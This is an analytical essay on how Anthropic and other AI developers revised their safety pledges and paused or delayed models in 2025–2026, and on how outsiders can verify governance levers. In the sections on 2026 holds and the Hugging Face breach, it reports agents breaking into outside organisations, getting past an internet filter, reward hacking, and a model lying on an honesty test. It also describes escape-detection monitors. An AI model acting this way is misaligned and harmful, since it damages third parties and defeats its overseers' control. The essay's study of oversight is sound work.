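The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping people make biological weapons, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

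In that version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a model's level. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that the pause commitment was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

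Anthropic did not accept competition as a reason to weaken these promises. It could imagine loosening them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. It added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models at Anthropic.

### Four revisions

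Anthropic added the exception for competitors in October 2024. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The new version also let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance when the full safeguards weren't ready.

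By then, Anthropic had broken some of its own rules. It admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The 2024 version lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, but it was also relaxing a deadline it had just missed.

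Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) on 31 March 2025. About seven weeks later, it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, which it applied because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out on launch day that the company hadn't kept the 2023 promise. Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the 2023 promise had also covered the tests that would warn the company when a model was approaching those thresholds.

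It is partly fair to say that Anthropic dropped the commitment quietly. Anthropic stated clearly in the policy's changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment, because capability thresholds don't fall into neat levels. But the summary on its website mentions only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require Anthropic to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users. This may be correct,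 but nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the older standard in time. If it couldn't, the older wording would have required equivalent interim measures or a delay.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, but it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals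 of its own. The pause pledge would have mattered more at higher thresholds, where Anthropic doubted that it could build the safeguards alone.

The board approved every revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could object to a change but not block it. The trustees' influence over the board seems to have grown more slowly than planned. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete found only four directors listed in May 2025.

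The public had almost no notice of the four revisions. According to Anthropic's version history, each took effect on the day it was announced. Until 2026, the company promised to publish changes before they took effect. The current wording, "prior to or on" the effective date, allows publication on the same day.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

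The argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier lowers total risk. That is hard to test, and every developer can claim this about itself. If five companies each conclude that their own pause would achieve little, none of them pauses, even if all five would prefer to pause together.

Anthropic tried to solve this with conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it also promises to delay if necessary to match their safety.

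These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of making a strong safety case. All four would succeed only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so the commitment to match them usually wouldn't apply.

The early thresholds were also hard to use. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

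Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. This is a serious objection to strict pledges, because a company that must pause after a bad test result has a reason to avoid getting one. But it is also an argument for keeping the pledge and having someone outside the company judge the tests.

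Some safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An unconditional pledge could therefore have meant an indefinite pause. Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would undermine the policy's purpose. Admitting that it no longer intended to keep the promise was also more honest than weakening the definitions.

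In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Outsiders learn more this way. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of a goal to build a better internal method for finding ways around the company's biological-weapons filters, and records that the company met the goal nearly three months early. However, a company can meet all its goals for improving safeguards and still release a model for which those safeguards are inadequate.

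The new policy still has thresholds with consequences. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its share sale. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It delayed training its next model that November, though the policy did not require it to.

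### A pledge or a forecast

Critics argue that a rule the company can rewrite is only a forecast of how it will behave. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of compute wouldn't tolerate pledges that cut their returns. In the discussion under the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

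Frequent revision makes such a forecast unreliable. If each revision had a 10% chance of removing a promise, the promise would have a 48% chance of surviving seven revisions (0.9⁷). An outsider deciding how much to rely on a pledge should therefore consider both how strict it sounds and how often the company revises it.

The critics understate what the pledge achieved. Anthropic says it built better filters against biological weapons to comply with ASL-3, and it applied them to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. The pledge seems to have worked when compliance was manageable, but it ended before anyone could see whether Anthropic would accept a long, expensive pause. The 2024 competitor exception had also weakened it long before the revision that drew most of the criticism.

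### Competitor clauses elsewhere

Other developers have similar exceptions. METR found in December 2025 that nine of twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, while all twelve provided for updates.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which could apply before the competitor had passed the threshold. Google DeepMind's clause is looser. The company said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar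 ones.

Even OpenAI's conditions could let it weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose its safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a careless competitor's score 40. OpenAI could lower its score to 41 and still be more protective than the competitor. It could also argue that the competitor's model had already created most of the danger, so the overall risk had barely changed.

Meta may not need such a clause, because it bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company's model already enabled that scenario, Meta could argue that its own wasn't unique. OpenAI avoids this problem in its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release can't change that baseline, so OpenAI would have to admit that its model was dangerous before invoking the exception.

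### What would have made the pledge harder to change

There are at least four ways to make a rule hard to amend. The table lists them in order of likely effect and shows estimates of how each would have altered the three most important changes since 2025.

| Measure | Next-level promise, March 2025 | Insider exemption, May 2025 | Pause pledge, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent of an outside body | Probably little | Uncertain | Could have blocked the change |
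| 90-day delay | Old promise covers Opus 4 | Old standard covers Opus 4 | Old pledge lasts until 25 May 2026 |
| Legal force | Little, because Anthropic changed the text first | Same | Same |
| Publication of differences | Already in place | Already in place | Better scrutiny, same outcome |

Outside consent comes first because it is the only one of the four that could have kept the pause pledge in place indefinitely. If the trust had held a veto, Anthropic would have had to persuade people with no financial stake. They might well have agreed, since the argument about competitors is reasonable. A state official would be harder to persuade. California's agreement with OpenAI, which can end only if both sides consent, shows that a state can hold such a veto. Anthropic's 2026 policy already includes a small consent right. Both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report if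 it justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous too.

A delay would have had a smaller but more certain effect. With a 90-day wait, the March 2025 revision would have taken effect on 29 June, more than a month after Opus 4 launched. Anthropic would have had to write the ASL-4 tests, postpone the launch or openly break its promise. A company could get around the delay by amending its rules earlier, but it would have to decide before it knew which model the old rules would interfere with.

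Making Anthropic's promises legally binding would have done little by itself, because the company generally changed them before breaking them. The late evaluation in 2024 is an exception. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That is about 26 minutes of sales at $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's reported revenue in early 2026. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Legal enforcement would matter much more if someone other than the company set the framework's minimum content.

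Publication comes last because Anthropic already did most of it. But while its website links to marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions, it lists none for the 2026 rewrite, where a clear list of abandoned promises would have helped most. The other measures still depend on publication, since nobody can object during a 90-day delay to a change they haven't noticed.

Rigid rules have drawbacks too. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed half of a set of tasks related to self-replication would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later concluded that this level of ability didn't justify them. If Anthropic couldn't have amended the rule, it might have paused for little benefit, and other companies would have learned to write vaguer rules. A reasonable compromise would let a company tighten its rules immediately but require consent and a delay before loosening them, with a short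 emergency exception.

Someone outside the company would also need a say in what the rules mean. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anthropic's 2025 policy left ambiguous cases to the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, so an outside party that could only veto amendments could not have stopped the company from reinterpreting the text.

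## What held models back in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, but later that year Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all held models back. These decisions are useful evidence about structural levers because executives have the strongest reasons to ignore a lever when they have a valuable model ready to release. The last column of the table gives the most visible cause of each decision, which may not be the only one.

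| Date in 2026 | Decision | Decision-maker | Stated trigger | Length and stated cost | Visible cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February–June | Limit Mythos to cyber-defence partners | Anthropic | Hacking ability, with safeguards not ready | About 4 months; much of a lead of several months | Executive discretion |
| June | Freeze Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | — | — | Government |
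| Summer | Pause riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions in tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Incident |
| August | Pause some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Hugging Face breach | 2 weeks | Incident |
| By mid-September | Delay Muse | Meta | Safety and security concerns | — | Executive discretion, perhaps an incident |
| Late September | Pause training and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI | Agent got past an internet filter | Until OpenAI has confidence in new safeguards | Incident |
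| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour | October release dropped | Staff concerns and executive discretion |
| 30 September | Restrict first access to Gemini 4 Argon | Google | — | — | Executive discretion |
| November | Hold back general release of some new models | Anthropic | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves; "costly delays" | Executive discretion |
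| November | Delay training of next model | Anthropic | Security and alignment | At least 6 weeks; "very substantial" | Executive discretion |
| November | Keep new models out of capabilities research | Anthropic | AI improving AI too quickly | 14 days per model | New company rule |

The June freeze is the only entry in which the developer didn't make the decision. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, an executive order from the same month created a de facto licensing regime for releases. If developers now expect the government to object to risky launches, some later decisions may be less voluntary than they look.

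Even the stated trigger for a pause can be disputed. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced OpenAI's late-September pause to a training run on 20 September, in which an agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

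Google's restriction seems to have been mild. Google announced Argon with limited access on 30 September, but had rolled out four Gemini 4 models by 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited Meta's delay of Muse while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Muse had broken into another company during a security test that summer, which may have contributed to the delay.

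### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei gave these dates in October, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic had waited for stronger safeguards against hacking and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

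Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Defenders therefore had at most about eight months from February before another developer's model had similar abilities. That could still be enough time to fix many serious flaws.

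No public account links the decision to limit Mythos to a few customers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the board or a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, so executive discretion is the most natural explanation. A shortage of chips could also explain the limit. If the reason was safety, the date of a wider release would depend on when safeguards were ready, but if it was a chip shortage, the date would depend on when new computing capacity arrived. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing when each happened.

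Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He chose the examples himself, so the list can't show how often the company made the opposite choice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

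### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

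Both developers then paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI paused for two weeks and also held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause at the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

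The incidents are a convincing cause of the pauses because both companies stopped the kind of training they blamed for the incidents. They had concluded that models could learn to earn rewards in unintended ways, such as cheating on a test or taking harmful actions to finish a task. Before the incidents, Anthropic had argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Its later pause suggests that the incidents changed its view, although the public evidence doesn't rule out that the board asked for the pause.

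The breach also changed how the companies respond to warnings. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the work pauses automatically. In June, OpenAI's responders had let a suspicious hacking evaluation continue. The new rule is a structural change because work now stops unless somebody can justify continuing. It could still fail if a hurried employee marks an alert as resolved without understanding it.

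Anthropic built a similar tool, which blocks anything that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Teams that it had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. It had started moving about 150 product engineers in April, so the July breach can't have caused that move.

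Google's record suggests that an incident isn't always enough to hold a model back. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google then released its four Gemini 4 models within about two months. Public embarrassment may partly explain OpenAI's stronger reaction. The incidents also differed in seriousness, since Gemini guessed passwords or found them in a public repository, while OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

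### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reported 1,224 signatures soon after publication and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

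Some people in the industry credited the letter with the August pauses. "Roon", a commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" The letter and the incidents fit the timing equally well, because OpenAI disclosed its breach a week before the letter and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents about two days after it.

The letter also doesn't look much like pressure from below. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, who help decide what their companies train. An early count using staff numbers from LinkedIn found signatures from 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI unit. The signatories made no threats, whereas in November 2023 more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit if the board didn't resign.

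The letter may still have made pausing easier. An executive who worries that competitors will race ahead has less reason to worry if those competitors' senior researchers have said publicly that they want the option of slowing down. This effect would be hard to detect from outside, but messages among executives in early August might show whether anyone cited the letter when arguing for a pause.

Critics thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said it played down the danger by leaving unclear whether "emerging risks" meant today's security breaches or human extinction. thezvi agreed the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was.

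Supporters of pacing also disagree about what one company can do. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, said developers must coordinate because none will stop alone. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, replying to similar comments by Roon, said each developer can already slow itself down and that doing so would slow the others too. His argument is plausible if companies train faster mainly because they fear being overtaken, but much weaker if a competitor would use the delay to take the lead. Anthropic's next decision was a small test of this disagreement.

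### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if necessary.

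Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own. These are specific, time-consuming tasks that fit the stated reason for the delay. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

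Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He estimates that American developers usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that. Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress, though. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects are continuing, so Anthropic can use whatever they find when the large run starts.

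The 14-day wait responds to Amodei's fear that AI models, which already help to build their successors, may soon do so without human involvement, a process called full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models' capabilities. Staff may use the model for safety, security and alignment work as soon as the company clears it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

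A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they work 1.6 times as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. In 14 days they get 22.4 days' worth of work done instead of 28. With the new model they can make up the difference in 2.8 days, so the wait delays them by about three days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by 12 to 18 days.

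If the new model made them ten times as fast, the 14-day wait would delay their work by almost 12 days. So the rule has the largest effect when a model is a huge improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it. But it would add very little if Anthropic's safety review already took two weeks. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will check or log how staff use the model during the wait.

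### Publicity, chips and regulation

The most common sceptical explanation is publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly both preparing trillion-dollar share sales when they disclosed their summer pauses. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it publicised the six-week delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called in September for slower improvements in models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

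Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is poor evidence that investors liked the delay. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors could also have read about the delay weeks earlier in Anthropic's prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus said the company had postponed pretraining for more than a month to guard against theft.

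Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which mentions the delay, is dated 26 October, so the company decided on it at least five weeks before Amodei's announcement. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date. Publicity could easily explain why Amodei wrote about the delay when he did, but it explains the delay itself less well, because the prospectus described it among risks that could slow the company and reduce revenue.

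A shortage of chips is harder to rule out. Postponing a large training run frees computing power for paying customers, and thezvi expects Anthropic to need more capacity than it has contracted for (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If the chips intended for the run weren't ready in November, Anthropic gave up little by delaying it and might have had to delay anyway. Records showing that Anthropic had enough chips available and assigned them to other work would be strong evidence against this explanation.

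The third suspicion is that developers slow down to win regulation that suits them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's proposals would let established companies write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress gives this argument some support. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules.

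Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrode state law. Amodei's November proposals went much further. They would let regulators block both training and release, and would leave states mostly free to set stricter rules. He argues that voluntary promises aren't enough because one careless company could endanger the public. Altman has acknowledged the suspicion too, saying the industry needs a way to set its pace that doesn't feel like regulatory capture or collusion.

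In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also answered people who think a six-week delay is far too short. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying the company's restraint had led to "costly delays". The company hasn't published the lost revenue, so outsiders can't tell how costly the delays were.

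### Whether a lever caused the decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both had formal levers when they made these decisions. Anthropic had a safety framework, a board committee and the trust, and OpenAI had a committee that could halt releases. But none of the companies' decisions in the table is publicly known to have come from a veto, a board order or a threat to executives' pay, and a lever can exist, or even be used, without changing the outcome.

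KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers had voiced. Whether the committee's veto mattered depends on who made that decision. If Altman cancelled the launch himself after reading the researchers' test results, the evaluations mattered but the veto didn't, even if the committee later approved the cancellation. If he wanted to launch and the committee refused, the veto caused the delay.

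Dated minutes could separate these possibilities by showing who proposed the delay, what management wanted beforehand and whether anyone changed position. A recorded objection from the chief executive would be especially strong evidence. The fact that a committee reviewed the model is much weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider is 30% confident that a committee caused a delay, and that such a review happens in 90% of cases where the committee causes a delay and 80% of cases where it doesn't. Learning that the committee reviewed the model raises the outsider's confidence only to about 33%.

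Suppose the outsider instead learns that the chief executive objected to the delay. If such objections appear in 50% of delays that a committee causes but only 2% of other delays, the outsider's confidence that a committee caused this one rises from 30% to about 91%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why "the committee refused and the chief executive disagreed" is much more informative than "the committee reviewed it".

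Even without meeting minutes, the timing of a delay can help show whether a safety threshold caused it. If one did, the delay should start when a model crosses the threshold and end when the required safeguards are ready. OpenAI's August pause started after a public breach and lasted two weeks, which looks more like an emergency decision by executives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

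A lever may be useful even if no one records an objection. An executive who expects a committee to refuse may never propose the launch, so a strong veto could produce no refusals. To detect this, an investigator would need earlier drafts of launch plans, which could show whether dates moved or safeguards were added before the committee formally reviewed the model.

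## What outsiders can check: disclosures, audits and embedded evaluators

Because draft launch plans rarely leave the company, outsiders usually have to judge a lever from what the developer publishes, what the law requires it to file and what its employees say. For each lever, the table lists what outsiders can see, what a company could easily fake, and what access outsiders would need to judge the lever conclusively.

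| Lever | What an outsider can see | What a company can fake cheaply | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board composition | Charters, share classes and directors' names | Independence, by choosing directors who defer to executives | Board papers and minutes from disputed decisions |
| Pay tied to risk | Executive pay at listed companies | A safety bonus with easy milestones | The pay committee's criteria and its decisions after incidents |
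| Protected compute share | A percentage, if the company announces one | The share, by relabelling product work as safety | Job logs, an agreed definition and a list of refused requests |
| Release veto | The committee's written powers, and occasionally a delay | Activity, by reviewing launches that nobody disputes | Dated minutes, and launch plans from before the review |
| Separation from revenue | Announced departments and their heads | A new department that still depends on product managers | Budgets, reporting lines and pay records |

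Board composition is the easiest lever for outsiders to confirm, because a charter has legal force. Use of a veto is among the hardest to confirm, because if a committee approves every launch, the public record looks the same whether the launches were safe or the members were afraid to object.

### Auditing a claimed 10% compute share

Suppose a developer announces that 10% of its R&D compute went to safety last quarter. The software that assigns its chips logged 100 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), of which 10 million carry a safety label. An auditor could test the claim in five steps:

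1. **Agree on a definition.** The auditor and the company write down what counts before anyone opens the logs. They might borrow Anthropic's rule, which treats evenly mixed work as capability work.
2. **Check the total.** The auditor compares the logs with chip inventories, cloud bills and electricity use. If another 20 million hours of capability work ran on a cluster missing from the logs, the true share is 10 ÷ 120, or 8.3%.
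3. **Draw a sample.** The auditor picks 200 of the 10 million safety-labelled GPU-hours at random and finds the job behind each one.
4. **Read the jobs.** The auditor looks at the code and data, asks who requested the job, and finds out how the team used the result.
5. **Reclassify.** Suppose 40 of the 200 hours turn out to be product work. That is 20% of the sample, so the best estimate of the safety share falls from 10% to 8%.

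With a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error on that 20% is about 5.5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200)). The true safety share is therefore probably between 7.4% and 8.6%, a range narrow enough to reject the company's claim.

A sample with no errors is reassuring only if it is large. If all 200 hours pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1.5% of the labelled compute is mislabelled, so the true share is at least 9.8%. If the auditor had checked only 30 hours, up to 9.5% could be mislabelled at the same confidence, and the true share could be as low as about 9%.

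An auditor who samples jobs instead of hours could miss a much larger error. Suppose the safety-labelled compute comes from 1,000 jobs, and one of them is a product training run that used 3 million of the 10 million hours. Without that run, the safety share is 7%. An auditor who picks 50 jobs at random has a 95% chance of missing the run. If the auditor picks 50 hours at random instead, each hour has a 30% chance of belonging to the run, so the chance of missing it is less than one in 50 million (0.7⁵⁰).

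Auditors can disagree about what counts as safety work, however large their sample. If a company labels 10% of its hours as safety work and 15% of those hours are borderline, a lenient auditor would report 10% and a strict one 8.5%. Two auditors could classify the same jobs separately and publish how often they disagreed. They should also check some hours without a safety label, since the company may have missed safety work there. They also need records of requests that executives refused, which were the main complaint of OpenAI's Superalignment team and don't appear in job logs.

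The second step would be easier if developers declared large training runs in advance. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that developers tell governments or the public a run's expected dates, compute, data and capability level. These details should be roughly consistent with each other, so an outsider who saw a long run with little declared compute would know to ask questions.

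### Laws, filings and pledges

Securities filings cover board structure and executive pay, but only at listed companies. Anthropic now has to report on both, while OpenAI doesn't. Filings are also written for investors, so a safety decision tends to appear in them only if it could affect the business, as Anthropic's training delay did.

State laws reach private developers too. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive names three that the company supported:

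- **California's SB 53** makes a large developer describe its internal governance in its published framework. If the framework includes a release veto, the state can penalise the company for ignoring it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The law doesn't make them disclose safety compute or executive bonuses.
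- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires safety disclosures, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.
- **Illinois's SB 315** adds independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend on the standard auditors apply, since a company could easily pass an audit against a vague framework that it wrote itself.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the structural levers more directly. Developers that sign it agree to give the people managing severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. They also send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and normally have to bring in independent evaluators. But the code doesn't quantify "enough", the public may see only summaries, and Meta declined to sign.

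The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, which is voluntary and has no legal force. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed a similar "Paris call", which commits the companies to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed the call, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

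Employees can reveal what these documents leave out, such as an executive overruling a reviewer. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Staff in other jobs have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, which may not protect them if they report an override that broke no law. Staff at a listed company can also tell the SEC about false statements to investors, which makes a fabricated compute figure riskier to publish in a filing than in a blog post.

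Courts can obtain the records that would settle disputes about vetoes. The best public evidence about OpenAI's safety committee came from its chair's testimony at the Musk trial. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case could make internal minutes and messages public. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the parties may settle before the evidence becomes public.

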